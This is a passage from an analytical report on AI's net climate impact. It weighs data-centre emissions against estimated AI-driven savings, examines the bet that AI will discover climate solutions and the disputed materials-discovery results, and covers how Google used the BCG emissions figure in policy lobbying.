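If costs fall by 15% each time total production doubles, going from 5 reactors to 20 would cut the cost of the next one by 28%. But the 15% is an assumption that may be wrong for small reactors. Much of the 45 GW also comes from early agreements that don't commit anyone to build.

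Orders from data centres encourage gas technology in the same way. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine production to 24 GW a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to reach 30 GW by the end of the decade. The IEA tested whether energy companies' share prices had become more closely tied to those of AI companies since the launch of ChatGPT, and found no significant change for most of the sector. The strongest links were for US nuclear companies and for makers of gas turbines and grid equipment, which suggests that investors don't see AI as a boost to clean energy in general.

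### Other gains that the estimates omit

Stern and colleagues think their estimate misses benefits that spread from one sector to another. For instance, if AI helps chemists find a cheaper car battery, the same battery could store solar power, which would make it easier to close gas plants. They also suggest a "positive rebound", in which AI saves energy in factories or data centres and the spare energy runs machines that capture carbon dioxide.

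The battery example is plausible, because people would buy cheaper batteries without further incentive. Carbon capture is less likely to follow automatically, since somebody has to pay for it and spare energy can just as easily go to making more goods. Stern and colleagues write that counting positive rebounds would probably make the savings significantly larger. That is true by definition, but counting negative rebounds would make the savings smaller.

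### Which effects can be totalled

The IEA does not combine its estimates into one net figure because they differ so much in scope and certainty. Its main energy scenarios include data centres' electricity use but leave out the potential savings from AI and the extra demand from growth.

The estimates below also overlap, so adding the rows would count some emissions twice. For example, cheaper oil raises consumption, which is a kind of rebound, and both can contribute to economic growth.

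| Effect | Direction | Approximate size (CO2 a year) | Can it go into a total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Raises emissions | 420 Mt, if 30% of the IEA's potential savings were lost | Only as a test of different percentages |
| AI in oil and gas, minus AI's help to renewables | Raises emissions | 470 to 1,800 Mt | Only as a scenario, since it comes from one model |
| Faster economic growth | Raises emissions | Roughly 300 to 900 Mt in 2035, at today's emissions per unit of energy | Only as a scenario |
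| Competition for grid capacity and equipment | Probably raises emissions | Unknown | No |
| Renewable power contracts | Lower emissions | 0 to about 100 Mt, depending on additionality | Yes, as a range, if the data-centre figure is location-based |
| Early orders for nuclear, geothermal and storage | Probably lower emissions, mostly after 2030 | Unknown | No |
| Spillovers between sectors | Probably lower emissions | Unknown | No |

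## The bet that advanced AI will discover climate solutions

Most of the savings examined so far would come from existing software. The discovery claim is about future inventions, so someone could reject every estimate of those savings and still believe it.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the best-known version of this claim in October 2024, at a conference run by a think tank he funds. Schmidt mentioned ways to limit the damage, such as better batteries and power lines, but said AI's enormous needs would swamp all of them. When the presenters asked about conservation goals, he replied that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", Business Insider reported.

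Altman's promise to fix the climate, which came with his call for more computing power, is broader. He expects "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" to supply great ideas and the ability to carry them out. Abundant energy is a large part of what a climate solution would have to provide, so he is assuming part of what he promises. He also gives no date, which makes the promise very hard to test. The technology writer Siegler thinks the stakes justify some over-promising, and remarks that the vague timelines soften any failure to deliver.

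### The five-week calculation

The best argument for the bet is arithmetical. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 Mt in 2035. Ten years at that rate would be 3.5 Gt, which the world now emits in about five weeks by burning fuel. If AI brought the whole decline in global emissions forward by five weeks, it would repay the debt:

*emissions avoided = total fall in yearly emissions × time gained*

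Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from 35 Gt a year to zero over 35 years. If the decline starts a tenth of a year early, emissions are 0.1 Gt a year lower for 35 years, which adds up to 3.5 Gt. A curved path gives the same total if it starts and ends at the same levels.

The five-week speed-up required is very small for a technology that might transform science, but the calculation assumes that emissions fall to zero, that AI speeds up every part of the fall, and that AI is certain to work. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

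| Assumption | Speed-up needed to repay ten years of data-centre emissions |
|---|---|
| Emissions fall from 35 Gt to zero, and AI speeds up all of it | 5 weeks |
| Data centres also get the blame for 300 to 900 Mt a year from AI-driven economic growth | 10 to 19 weeks |
| Emissions fall only from 38 to 30 Gt | 5 months |
| AI speeds up a tenth of the fall to zero | 1 year |
| AI speeds up all of it, but with only a one-in-ten chance of success | 1 year |

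According to Gas Outlook, the IEA projects that emissions will fall from 38 to 30 Gt by mid-century under governments' stated policies. Doubt about whether AI will speed up the fall to zero is also multiplied by doubt about how much of the fall it could affect. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of speeding up a tenth of the fall, it would have to bring that tenth forward by ten years to justify the bet.

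In 2021 the IEA calculated that technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage would supply almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050 on its path to net zero. Its 2023 update, IEA (2023), put the share at about 35%, as some of those technologies had reached the market. If AI sped up only that 35%, the five weeks would become about fifteen.

The 35% applies to the cuts made in 2050. The share is smaller over the whole period because new technologies arrive late, and the agency expected most of the cuts before 2030 to come from technologies already on sale. IEEFA, a think tank that studies energy finance, reports that renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency account for over 82% of the cuts in the 2025 version of the path. The two figures are compatible because an electric process for making steel can count as electrification and still be a prototype.

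The arithmetic leaves a wide margin for the bet to succeed, but it can't show that AI will produce the speed-up or that the new data centres would cause it.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI has been most productive at computer prediction, the first of four stages an invention usually passes through before it cuts emissions. The later stages are a laboratory sample or test, a pilot plant or prototype, and a commercial product.

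In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a model trained on known crystals, had predicted 2.2 million new ones, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, so the method does find some real materials. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the results in a 2024 article and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted crystals were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

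A second dispute concerned the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that a computer has proposed. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. The software had often predicted ordered crystals when the robots had probably made known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random.

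MatterGen, a Microsoft model published in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals that should have a property the researcher specifies. In the main laboratory test, the team asked for a certain resistance to compression and made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance came within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound had been known since the 1970s and was in the model's training data. If that's right, the test is evidence that MatterGen can match a material to a requested property, but not that it invented a new one.

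Batteries are closer to a use that matters for the climate. According to the IEA's *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024), researchers from Microsoft and a US government laboratory screened 32.5 million possible solid electrolytes, the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes, and found 23 new ones with suitable properties. A Swedish team screened 45 million molecules for use in electrodes and kept nearly 4,600. The agency mentions only one team with results like these that went on to make and test what it found.

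The same IEA commentary lists AI-assisted work on carbon-capture materials, biofuel enzymes and catalysts for making hydrogen. A promising capture material still has to survive thousands of cycles in hot, dirty exhaust gas, and manufacturers have to produce it by the tonne. Screening usually covers only a few properties, so researchers still have to check how a material behaves at different temperatures and alongside the other parts of a device, and work out how to make it.

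Researchers made progress on those weaknesses in 2026. An MIT team added a component to materials-design models that helps them propose stable, practical compounds (Winn, 2026, *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*). A Berkeley Lab model takes minutes to predict which compounds, including unwanted impurities, will form as a mixture heats up (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes*). This could prevent many failed attempts to make a material. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex simulations from start to finish, a job that used to need a specialist.

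All three are better research tools rather than new energy products, as is an MIT-led model that links written descriptions of materials to their crystal structures. *MIT model links crystal structures with language to aid materials searches* (Nordqvist, 2026) states that the work doesn't demonstrate a commercially ready battery.

AI has controlled real fusion machines. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in 2022 that a model trained in a simulator could adjust the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds extremely hot gas, to keep the gas in the shapes the researchers wanted. A Princeton-led team later used a similar method at a reactor in San Diego to avoid a common instability. But a fusion power station also has to produce far more electricity than it consumes, breed its own fuel and withstand years of neutron bombardment.

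In 2024, a German-led team reported using machine learning to search about a million virtual molecules for a better layer in solar cells made from perovskites, a cheap family of crystals. The team needed only about 150 experiments, and its best test cell turned 26.2% of the light into electricity. That's a strong laboratory result, but perovskites tend to degrade in heat and moisture, and a solar panel has to last for decades.

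AI-designed alternative proteins are already in shops. The Chilean company NotCo, for example, uses machine learning to choose combinations of plants that imitate milk or meat. But plant milk cuts emissions only if it replaces dairy, and nobody has published a trial showing how many more people switch because AI chose the ingredients.

| Field | What AI has done | Furthest stage reached in these examples |
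|---|---|---|
| New crystals (GNoME, MatterGen) | Proposed structures, some with chosen properties | Laboratory synthesis, with novelty disputed |
| Batteries | Screened tens of millions of candidates | Laboratory synthesis and testing |
| Carbon capture | Generated candidate materials | Mostly prediction |
| Fusion | Controlled hot gas in research reactors | Laboratory experiment |
| Perovskite solar cells | Selected molecules for one layer | Laboratory test cell |
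| Alternative proteins | Chose ingredients | Commercial product, effect on emissions unmeasured |

This record is a weaker guide to the future than it would have been a few years ago. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that AI can't have original ideas is no longer a plausible reason to dismiss the bet. If the same ability carries over to chemistry and physics, results over the next five years could be very different from those of the last five.

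A computer can check a mathematical proof without a physical experiment, though, while energy research often needs one. Someone who wants to know whether a battery survives 3,000 charges has to charge it 3,000 times or find a quicker test that reliably predicts the outcome. Robotic laboratories help by handling more samples. The IEA reports that the A-Lab can process up to 100 times as many a day as a laboratory run by people. The dispute over its first results was about how to identify the compounds, not how fast the robots worked.

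### From a discovery to lower emissions

Speeding up one stage of a project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose it takes 5 years to find a cleaner cement and another 15 to test it, raise the money and build the plants. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, the total drops from 20 years to 15.05, a saving of about a quarter. Any further gain has to come from faster testing, fundraising or construction.

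Those numbers are invented, but the IEA considers finding a new material by computer to be "less than half of the innovation task", and the rest can take decades.

The agency's guide also tracks how 640 technologies fare after they are discovered. Only 3% of them moved up two steps of maturity in five years, according to IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). About 115 are commercially available but not widely used, and almost 80 of those have been available for more than five years. Around half of the 115 involve hydrogen, carbon capture, or efficiency and electrification in buildings.

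Progress is slower after a technology reaches the market than before. About 40% of the designs that were not yet on sale have advanced at least one step since 2020, compared with 20% of those that were already on sale. A faster search for new designs would not obviously help the second group much.

The reasons vary by technology:

- *Finance.* Companies have announced plants that could make 105 Mt of near-zero-emission steel a year, about 5% of today's production, but have taken a final investment decision on only 5% of that capacity. Almost 90% of announced carbon-capture projects have not reached that point either, according to IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives*.
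- *Regulation.* Rules that forbid grid operators to take any risk with supply also discourage them from replacing old equipment with newer, more flexible designs.
- *Split incentives.* A landlord pays for better insulation, and the tenant gets the lower bill.
- *Public acceptance.* The prospects for small nuclear reactors depend partly on whether communities welcome them.

Politics may matter most. The IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* projects that the market for near-zero-emission steel, cement, aluminium and ammonia in 2035 will be worth $5 billion under current policies, $20 billion under stated policies and $500 billion on the path to net zero. The agency says a $500 billion market requires a strong policy push.

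### Whether faster invention matters when deployment is slow

These figures suggest that the world is short of buyers and builders rather than ideas, and evidence from 2025 supports this. Around 80% of solar and wind power already costs less than power from coal or gas, and the world added a record 800 GW of renewable capacity that year. IEA's *Gap between ambition and progress underscores need for stronger, targeted international collaboration* reports that energy-related emissions still rose slightly.

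But deployment often depends on invention, because many technologies are held back until someone finds a way to make them cheaper. Governments have to push near-zero-emission steel because it costs more than ordinary steel. If a new process made it cost less, steelmakers would have a reason to switch without government pressure. Something similar has happened with batteries. Their price has fallen by 75% in a decade, and electric cars now make up about a quarter of car sales.

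That is probably the best reply to the deployment objection. It also fits Schmidt's pessimism, because people might still buy a cheaper car even if countries aren't organised enough to tax carbon.

The reply doesn't apply to every technology. Capturing carbon from a cement kiln will always cost more than letting it escape, however good the material, so somebody has to require it or pay for it. Laboratory research was also only part of the reason batteries improved. Government policies created a market for electric cars, which led researchers to improve lithium-ion batteries, and much of the progress came after the batteries were already on sale. The growing market then attracted more research. The IEA's guide now lists fourteen battery chemistries, nearly three times as many as in 2020.

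If AI helped battery costs fall faster as production grows, the savings would still depend on how much production grew. The IEA projects that the cost of electric-car batteries will fall by 15% each time cumulative production doubles. If AI raised this to 20%, three doublings would cut the cost by 49% instead of 39%, making the final battery about 17% cheaper.

AI could also help with deployment directly. Engineers use *digital twins*, detailed virtual copies of a plant or process, to test designs before construction. The IEA thinks these could sharply reduce the cost of first-of-a-kind projects, which are usually the hardest to finance. AI might also free capacity on power lines, as discussed above. These uses matter to the bet because they shorten the 15 years in the cement example rather than the 5. But many innovators who are scaling up a technology currently lack access to such tools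 or the skills to use them. Projects also need banks to lend and councils to approve sites, which software can't guarantee.

However, the AI boom may be taking more money from clean-energy inventors than it gives them. AI companies attracted almost 30% of the world's venture capital in 2025, while energy's share declined, according to Energize's *Batteries lead global energy patent surge, says IEA*. High interest rates contributed to that decline, and some of the AI money goes to useful research. Venture funding for AI in industrial innovation nearly doubled that year. But only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies whose product depends on AI, according to IEA's *Artificial intelligence*.

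### Betting on AI or constraining it

Schmidt's premise has held up in one respect, since warming passes 1.5°C by around 2030 in every IEA scenario, including the most ambitious. Getting back below that level by 2100 would require removing carbon dioxide from the air with methods that are unproven at large scale, according to IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*. This strengthens the case for invention, because no cheap removal technology exists.

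However, further emissions still do harm even if the world misses a target. In the same scenarios, warming in 2050 ranges from just under 1.7°C to 2°C, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C this century. The goals are also less out of reach than Schmidt's "anyway" implies, since global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. In fairness to Schmidt, data centres account for a small part of the difference between these scenarios.

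Schmidt's two statements are also in tension, because people who aren't organised enough to use the solutions they have may not be organised enough to use the ones AI discovers. The bet makes sense only if AI discovers inventions so cheap or convenient that they spread with little help, or if it makes organising much easier. Schmidt didn't say which he had in mind.

Schmidt's financial interests are a reason to scrutinize his bet. Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies building AI, and asks whether AI's benefits to society justify the gamble. The tech-critical newsletter Disconnect describes the choice Schmidt offered as missing the targets without AI or emitting even more with its help. That framing leaves out other options, though neither it nor his financial stake shows that the bet is a bad one.

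One option missing from this bet is to build the data centres but supply them with cleaner power. Companies can pay for new clean plants, choose sites on cleaner grids, or wait for a grid connection instead of burning gas on site. This keeps nearly all of the possible benefit and puts fewer emissions at risk. The drawback is delay, which supporters of the bet can object would add substantially to emissions if AI is about to transform energy research. By the arithmetic above, putting off the whole decline by a year would add 35 Gt. But supporters would need evidence that the delayed data centres would have sped up the decline, which is the point in dispute.

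Another option is to fund AI research on energy problems. Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a project, funded by the US Department of Energy, that uses AI and X-ray experiments to improve catalysts for fuels and chemicals. But overall public spending on energy innovation has stopped growing, according to the IEA's *Energy Innovation Forum 2026* (2026). The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025. One per cent of that, $4 billion, would equal about four-fifths of that year's global investment in carbon capture.

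Targeted research depends on somebody choosing the right targets. A general model might find a connection that no funding agency thought to look for, and its abilities might depend on the very large data centres that critics want to limit. The IEA notes that using AI for the harder steps, such as balancing many properties at once and planning how to manufacture a material, takes a lot of computing. This supports the bet somewhat, but the published successes in batteries, fusion and solar cells came from specialised models and screening programs. None of the developers has shown that a larger general-purpose data centre would have produced them sooner.

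### Observations that would change the odds

The bet can be partly tested, even though Altman and Schmidt set no deadline. In 2025, the IEA recorded 50 upgrades in the readiness of energy technologies, and 3 of the 18 breakthroughs it follows moved into a higher phase. These figures provide a baseline, but factors other than AI could also raise them, so the most informative evidence would compare similar projects with and without AI.

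Confidence in the bet should rise if:

- a material that AI found reaches a mass-market battery, solar panel or capture plant, and independent tests confirm that it is new and better
- well over 3% of tracked technologies move up two steps in five years, especially in fields where researchers use AI heavily
- battery costs fall by clearly more than 15% per doubling of production
- AI measurably shortens the time from a first design to a financed, permitted plant
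- developers of the largest models publish how much computing goes to energy research, and show that smaller models fail at the same tasks

Confidence in this bet should fall if, by about 2030, most candidates from today's searches still exist only as database entries, or if the stock of 115 available but little-used technologies keeps growing. A series of important discoveries made with small, specialised models would also weaken the argument, even though it would help the climate, because those discoveries wouldn't have needed the new data centres.

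## Adding up the balance, and what a justification needs beyond it

To test the net-benefit claim, someone has to reduce a potential saving to the part that AI would really cause, then subtract data centres' emissions. One formula does both:

*net saving = P × a × f × (1 − r) − E*

- *P* is the potential saving in a given year.
- *a* is the share of that potential that adoption delivers.
- *f* is the share of the adopted savings that would not have happened without AI.
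- *r* is the rebound effect.
- *E* is data centres' emissions in the same year.

*The Net Climate Impact of AI* (Turliuk, 2025), an MIT graduate thesis, proposes a similar equation, the Net Climate Impact Score, which also accounts for when the emissions and savings occur.

The IEA's figures for 2035 are P = 1,400 Mt, from wide adoption of existing AI, and E = 350 Mt. If f = 1 and r = 0, the two sides balance when a = 350 ÷ 1,400 = 25%. In the agency's faster case, with E = 500 Mt, break-even adoption is 36%. The IEA gives the same comparison as a ratio, with potential savings four times data centres' emissions in its central case and three times in the faster one. Both percentages are shares of the uptake in the Widespread Adoption Case, which assumes less than universal use.

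A quarter sounds achievable, but the losses multiply:

| Case | a | f | r | Saving before subtracting E (Mt) | Net, E = 350 (Mt) | Net, E = 500 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 280 | −70 | −220 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 302 | −48 | −198 |
| Favourable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 806 | +456 | +306 |

In the middle case, each step keeps more than half of the saving that reaches it, but the result is still less than E. If a, f and (1 − r) are equal, each must exceed 63% to break even at 350 Mt, and 71% at 500 Mt.

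### Which inputs have evidence behind them

Engineers have measured several of the percentages behind P, though often at only a few sites, and the rest of the estimate comes from modelling. A larger P makes the test much easier to pass. With Stern and colleagues' 3.2 to 5.4 Gt, AI would need to deliver only about 6.5% to 11% of the potential. But they had already modelled how far AI would speed up adoption, so applying a and f to their figure would partly count the same losses twice.

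Estimating a requires knowing how far existing applications have spread, but IEA (2025) notes a lack of credible indicators. IEA (2026) describes most successes so far as individual case studies. Some deployments are large. One platform manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, although its purpose is to cut demand when the grid is short of power, which doesn't necessarily save energy overall. Old equipment limits adoption, since only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart and just over a quarter of its cars have a digital connection. Many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on physical assets, so they have a reason to prefer a new power line to software that does the same job for less.

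There is even less evidence for f. A trial that compares AI with a building's existing controls gives a rough idea of f for one use, but nobody has estimated it for the whole economy. John Sterman, a management professor at MIT, ran a simulation that shows how a successful technology can still have a low f. Walsh reports in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* that Sterman assumed ideas from AI would halve the cost of new nuclear plants. In the simulation, nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, so the climate benefit was negligible.

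For r, the IEA discusses rebound effects but gives no upper bound, and calls them "a key determinant of where AI stands in balance on emissions". The values of a, f and r in the table are therefore assumptions, and they determine whether the answer is positive.

E is the best supported of the five, but it covers all computing, which biases the test against AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tried to isolate AI. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records and classed a site as AI-oriented if it had documented AI hardware or the features that usually go with it, such as dense racks and liquid cooling. Under current policies, those sites' emissions rise from 20.4 Mt in 2024 to 68.7 Mt in 2030, about a fifth of what the IEA expects from all data centres that year.

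That is probably too low. The sites Xie and colleagues include use about 250 TWh in 2030, compared with 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in the IEA's projection, and many AI sites may have had too little public evidence to qualify. If AI accounts for half of the 350 Mt in 2035, break-even adoption falls from 25% to 12.5%.

E also leaves out the emissions from making chips, which biases the test in AI's favour. If manufacturing added a quarter to E (an invented figure), break-even would rise from 25% to 31%. This bias is probably smaller than the one against AI.

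The formula omits the emissions from faster economic growth, which could add roughly 300 to 900 Mt a year by 2035, more than either of these. Including them changes the favourable case from a saving of 456 Mt to a range between a saving of 156 Mt and an increase of 444 Mt.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) conclude in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* that AI's net effect on the climate is harmful. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model that links the world economy to the climate, and assumed it would cut emissions by 3 Gt in 2035, more than twice the potential the IEA estimates. In one scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other it sets off something like a new industrial revolution. With weak climate policy, AI raised emissions in both, adding 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the first and 0.8°C in the second.

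The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because two of their assumptions make AI look worse than it probably is. In their weak-policy scenario, emissions reach 61.8 Gt of CO2 in 2100 even without AI, whereas the IEA expects emissions to fall by mid-century under governments' stated policies. They also assume that AI emitted 220 Mt of CO2 around 2020, which is closer to the footprint of all data centres than to that of AI alone.

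### Whether the savings need the new data centres

Even a positive total would not be a reason to build more data centres, because it counts emissions from existing ones, which will continue whether or not new ones are built. When deciding whether to build, E should include only the emissions that new data centres add, roughly the 170 Mt increase that the IEA's central case implies between 2024 and 2035. In the favourable case, new data centres therefore have a net benefit only if at least 170 ÷ 806, or 21%, of the savings depend on them. In the cautious case, the share is 61%. Both shares are minimums, because older sites should emit less as grids get cleaner, so new sites would account for more than 170 Mt of the 2035 total.

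On today's evidence, that share is close to zero, because most of the measured savings came from systems that need little computing. It could rise, since the IEA reports that language models now help researchers and grid operators search large collections of data and text. Someone who accepts the discovery claim would expect a share far above 21%, but they would also be replacing the IEA's P, which excludes breakthroughs, with a number nobody can estimate yet.

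### Whether there is a cleaner way to get them

A chip does the same work whether a gas turbine or a wind farm powers it. So even if an emissions saving requires a new data centre, that data centre rarely has to be run in the most polluting way to achieve it.

Texas shows how much the choice matters. Xie and colleagues calculate that the state's AI data centres would emit about 17 Mt in 2030 if its grid got no cleaner. The grid improvement they expect would cut that to 10 Mt, but the on-site gas that developers have planned would raise it back to 16 Mt. The extra 6 Mt a year would come with no additional computing or climate savings.

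In this projection, on-site generators, mostly simple gas turbines, supply a fifth of the electricity for US AI data centres. As the grid gets cleaner, these generators add more emissions compared with grid power. If grids everywhere followed a path to net zero by 2050, AI data centres would emit 48.3 Mt in 2030, and 35% of that, about 17 Mt, would be the extra emissions from using on-site power in the United States. The projection assumes that developers carry out their documented plans and that sites keep using on-site power after they get a grid connection. Many developers intend to switch to the grid once connected, so the extra emissions may be smaller or end sooner.

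A government could also get some of the savings without AI, by requiring better insulation or ordinary automatic controls. The IEA makes the related point that AI can't remove the need for traditional efficiency policies. But this is a weak objection to privately funded data centres, since their investors mostly wouldn't have spent the money on insulation. It is a stronger objection when a government is deciding how to spend its own money or who should get scarce grid capacity.

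### Certain emissions now, uncertain savings later

Data centres emit as soon as they start running, while most of the savings need years of adoption. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the resulting gap a "carbon debt". They argue that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality", because repaying the debt doesn't undo the harm from the extra warming in the meantime. For example, ice that melts during those years doesn't refreeze when the savings arrive.

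Estimates of the emissions AI will add differ. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI's electricity demand could add 1.7 Gt between 2025 and 2030 under current policies (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth*). The IEA's central projection implies about 0.5 Gt, if emissions rise steadily from their 2024 level. One likely reason for the difference is that the IMF cites a forecast that data centres will use 1,500 TWh in 2030, while the IEA expects 950 TWh.

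In the favourable case, a net saving of 456 Mt a year would offset the IMF's 1.7 Gt of added emissions in just under four years. In the cautious case, the added emissions would keep accumulating.

Sterman and Turliuk are right about the principle, but a debt of this size does little damage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, so 1.7 Gt adds less than a thousandth of a degree. Timing matters much more if AI speeds up growth and the debt includes the emissions from that growth.

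Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument either. Suppose that only the cautious and favourable cases are possible. With E at 350 Mt, AI has a positive expected saving if the favourable case is more than 13% likely, because that case would save a net 456 Mt and the cautious case would add a net 70 Mt. With E at 500 Mt, the favourable case must be more than 42% likely. This calculation leaves out growth and assumes that the savings depend on the data centres.

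### The comparison with carbon offsets

A 2025 article in MIT Technology Review compared AI's climate promises to carbon offsets. An offset is a credit that a company buys for a cut in emissions somewhere else, such as when a landowner agrees not to fell a forest. The company then counts that cut against its own emissions. In both cases, people are asked to accept emissions now because of cuts that someone else is supposed to make.

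Carbon offsets often fail for the same reasons that shrink P. If a landowner never meant to fell a forest, the credit for preserving it represents no real reduction in emissions, which is the problem f describes. If loggers move to the next valley instead, part of the reduction is lost, much as it is with a rebound.

AI's promised savings are worse than offsets in that nobody is accountable for delivering them. A credit normally has a named project that an auditor can visit, such as a forest, as well as a stated number of tonnes and a registry that cancels it after use. There is no list of factories and lorry fleets that have agreed to deliver the 1,400 Mt, and no technology company owes anything if the savings don't happen.

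The comparison is too harsh in another way. A company buys an offset only for the claim it can make afterwards, so a worthless offset leaves it with nothing. But people pay for AI because it is useful to them, and a data centre that saves no emissions may still help doctors, programmers and students.

### Who pays and who gains

A positive total can include large losses for particular people. In *Power Hungry*, Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) modelled slow growth in renewable capacity and power lines alongside rising demand from AI, and found that US electricity prices could increase by 8.6%. A household that pays $150 a month would then pay about $155 more a year, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. The savings from AI would go first to businesses whose fuel bills fall.

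That is the case where electricity supply is constrained. If supply responds quickly, the IMF expects prices to rise only slightly. This is also the easiest condition for governments to meet, because they can charge data centres for the lines and power plants that serve them. Sterman and Turliuk want companies to pay these system-wide costs in full. If companies did, higher bills would no longer be a good argument against building, though some of the climate damage would still fall on people in poor countries who gain little from AI.

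### Three claims that need different evidence

Supporters have a simple reply to all this, which is that AI has other benefits and doesn't need to justify itself on climate grounds. It is a good reply, but it replaces the net-benefit claim with a different one. People who argue about AI and the climate often move between three claims:

| Claim | What someone has to show | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
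| AI is good for the climate | AI causes larger savings than all the emissions it causes, including those from growth | Large potential estimates, small measured savings |
| AI's emissions are tolerable | AI's benefits of every kind exceed its harms, including climate damage | Economic models support it, most strongly where governments price carbon |
| This data centre should run on gas | Starting sooner on gas is worth more than waiting or paying for cleaner power | Depends on the site, and global totals say almost nothing about it |

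The IMF made the second claim in 2025. It expected AI to raise world output by about 0.5% a year until 2030, and valued the damage from AI's extra emissions at $50.7 to $66.3 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost says IMF* (2025). The IMF called this cost "minor compared with the expected economic gains".

The IMF valued each tonne at $39, which is low. Ye and colleagues' version of DICE without AI gives $84 per tonne for 2025 under weak climate policy. At that price, 1.7 Gt would cost about $143 billion over the whole period, but 0.5% of world output is more than $500 billion in a single year, so the conclusion still holds.

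The emissions that come with growth add to the damage. In the MIT simulator, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the economy 25% larger, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). Ye and colleagues estimate that, with weak climate policy, the damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains in their moderate scenario and a quarter in their transformative one. With the best carbon tax in their model, it cancels 3.6% and 1.1%, respectively. So by their estimate, AI can be bad for the climate and still worth having, and climate policy makes it more worth having. These results assume that AI also helps people adapt to a warmer world, and they don't account for how the gains are shared.

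Supporters can also point out that few industries have to offset their emissions. Nobody asks film studios or furniture makers to prove that their products save more carbon than they emit. It would be unfair to demand this of AI alone, and a company that never claims a net benefit has no special duty to prove one. But Google and others have claimed one, so people can reasonably ask them for evidence. Treating AI like other industries also means that AI companies should pay the same carbon prices and meet the same pollution limits as everyone else.

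The last reply is that if new data centres would reduce emissions, each year of delay loses a year of savings. This is true only of savings that depend on those data centres. In the favourable case, if 21% of the savings depend on them, a year's delay loses about 170 Mt of savings and avoids about 170 Mt of emissions, so net emissions stay about the same.

Supporters of on-site gas rely on this reply more than anyone, because speed is their main reason for choosing gas. Xie and colleagues write that gas turbines can be installed within weeks, while new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The figure of weeks applies to a developer who already has the turbines. Manufacturers' order books are full, so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for large data centres.

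Even where running a data centre on gas is faster than waiting for a grid connection, the climate case for it is hard to make. On the IEA's assumptions, a 1 GW data centre that runs on gas for two years while it waits for a connection emits about 6 Mt of CO2. Waiting to start until it is connected would avoid all of those emissions. To make up for them, the data centre's computing would have to cut emissions by more than 3 Mt in each of those years. Google claims roughly that much for fuel-efficient routing worldwide, which Google Maps already provides without the new site.

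## How the claim is used in policy and lobbying

Google released the report by Dannouni and colleagues on 20 November 2023, ten days before governments met in Dubai for COP28, that year's United Nations climate conference. Google's announcement put AI's potential to cut global emissions by 5% to 10% next to the UN climate panel's finding that emissions need to fall by 43% by 2030. By those figures, AI would supply between 12% and 23% of the necessary cut. The announcement gave little indication that the 5% to 10% estimate was a consultancy's impression of its clients.

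BCG made only mild requests of governments alongside the figure. It asked them to share data, keep the technology affordable, train people, use AI in their own climate work and promote environmentally responsible AI. On 18 December, five days after the conference ended, Brandt and Lesser told policymakers that promoting responsible AI was critical but that they "must also pursue a policy agenda" for using AI on problems like climate change. Brandt and Lesser mentioned the Philippines, which was advocating the use of AI to adapt to a warmer climate and prepare for disasters. Those are good uses, but they don't support the percentage because they reduce the damage from climate change rather than reducing emissions.

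### Google's roadmap for the European Union

Google cited the same figure in April 2025, when it presented a policy roadmap for the European Union (EU). In *The AI opportunity for Europe's climate goals*, Kroeber-Riel (2025), who heads Google's government affairs in Europe, introduced the figure with the words "studies show" and added that 5% to 10% of global emissions is as much as the EU emits in a year.

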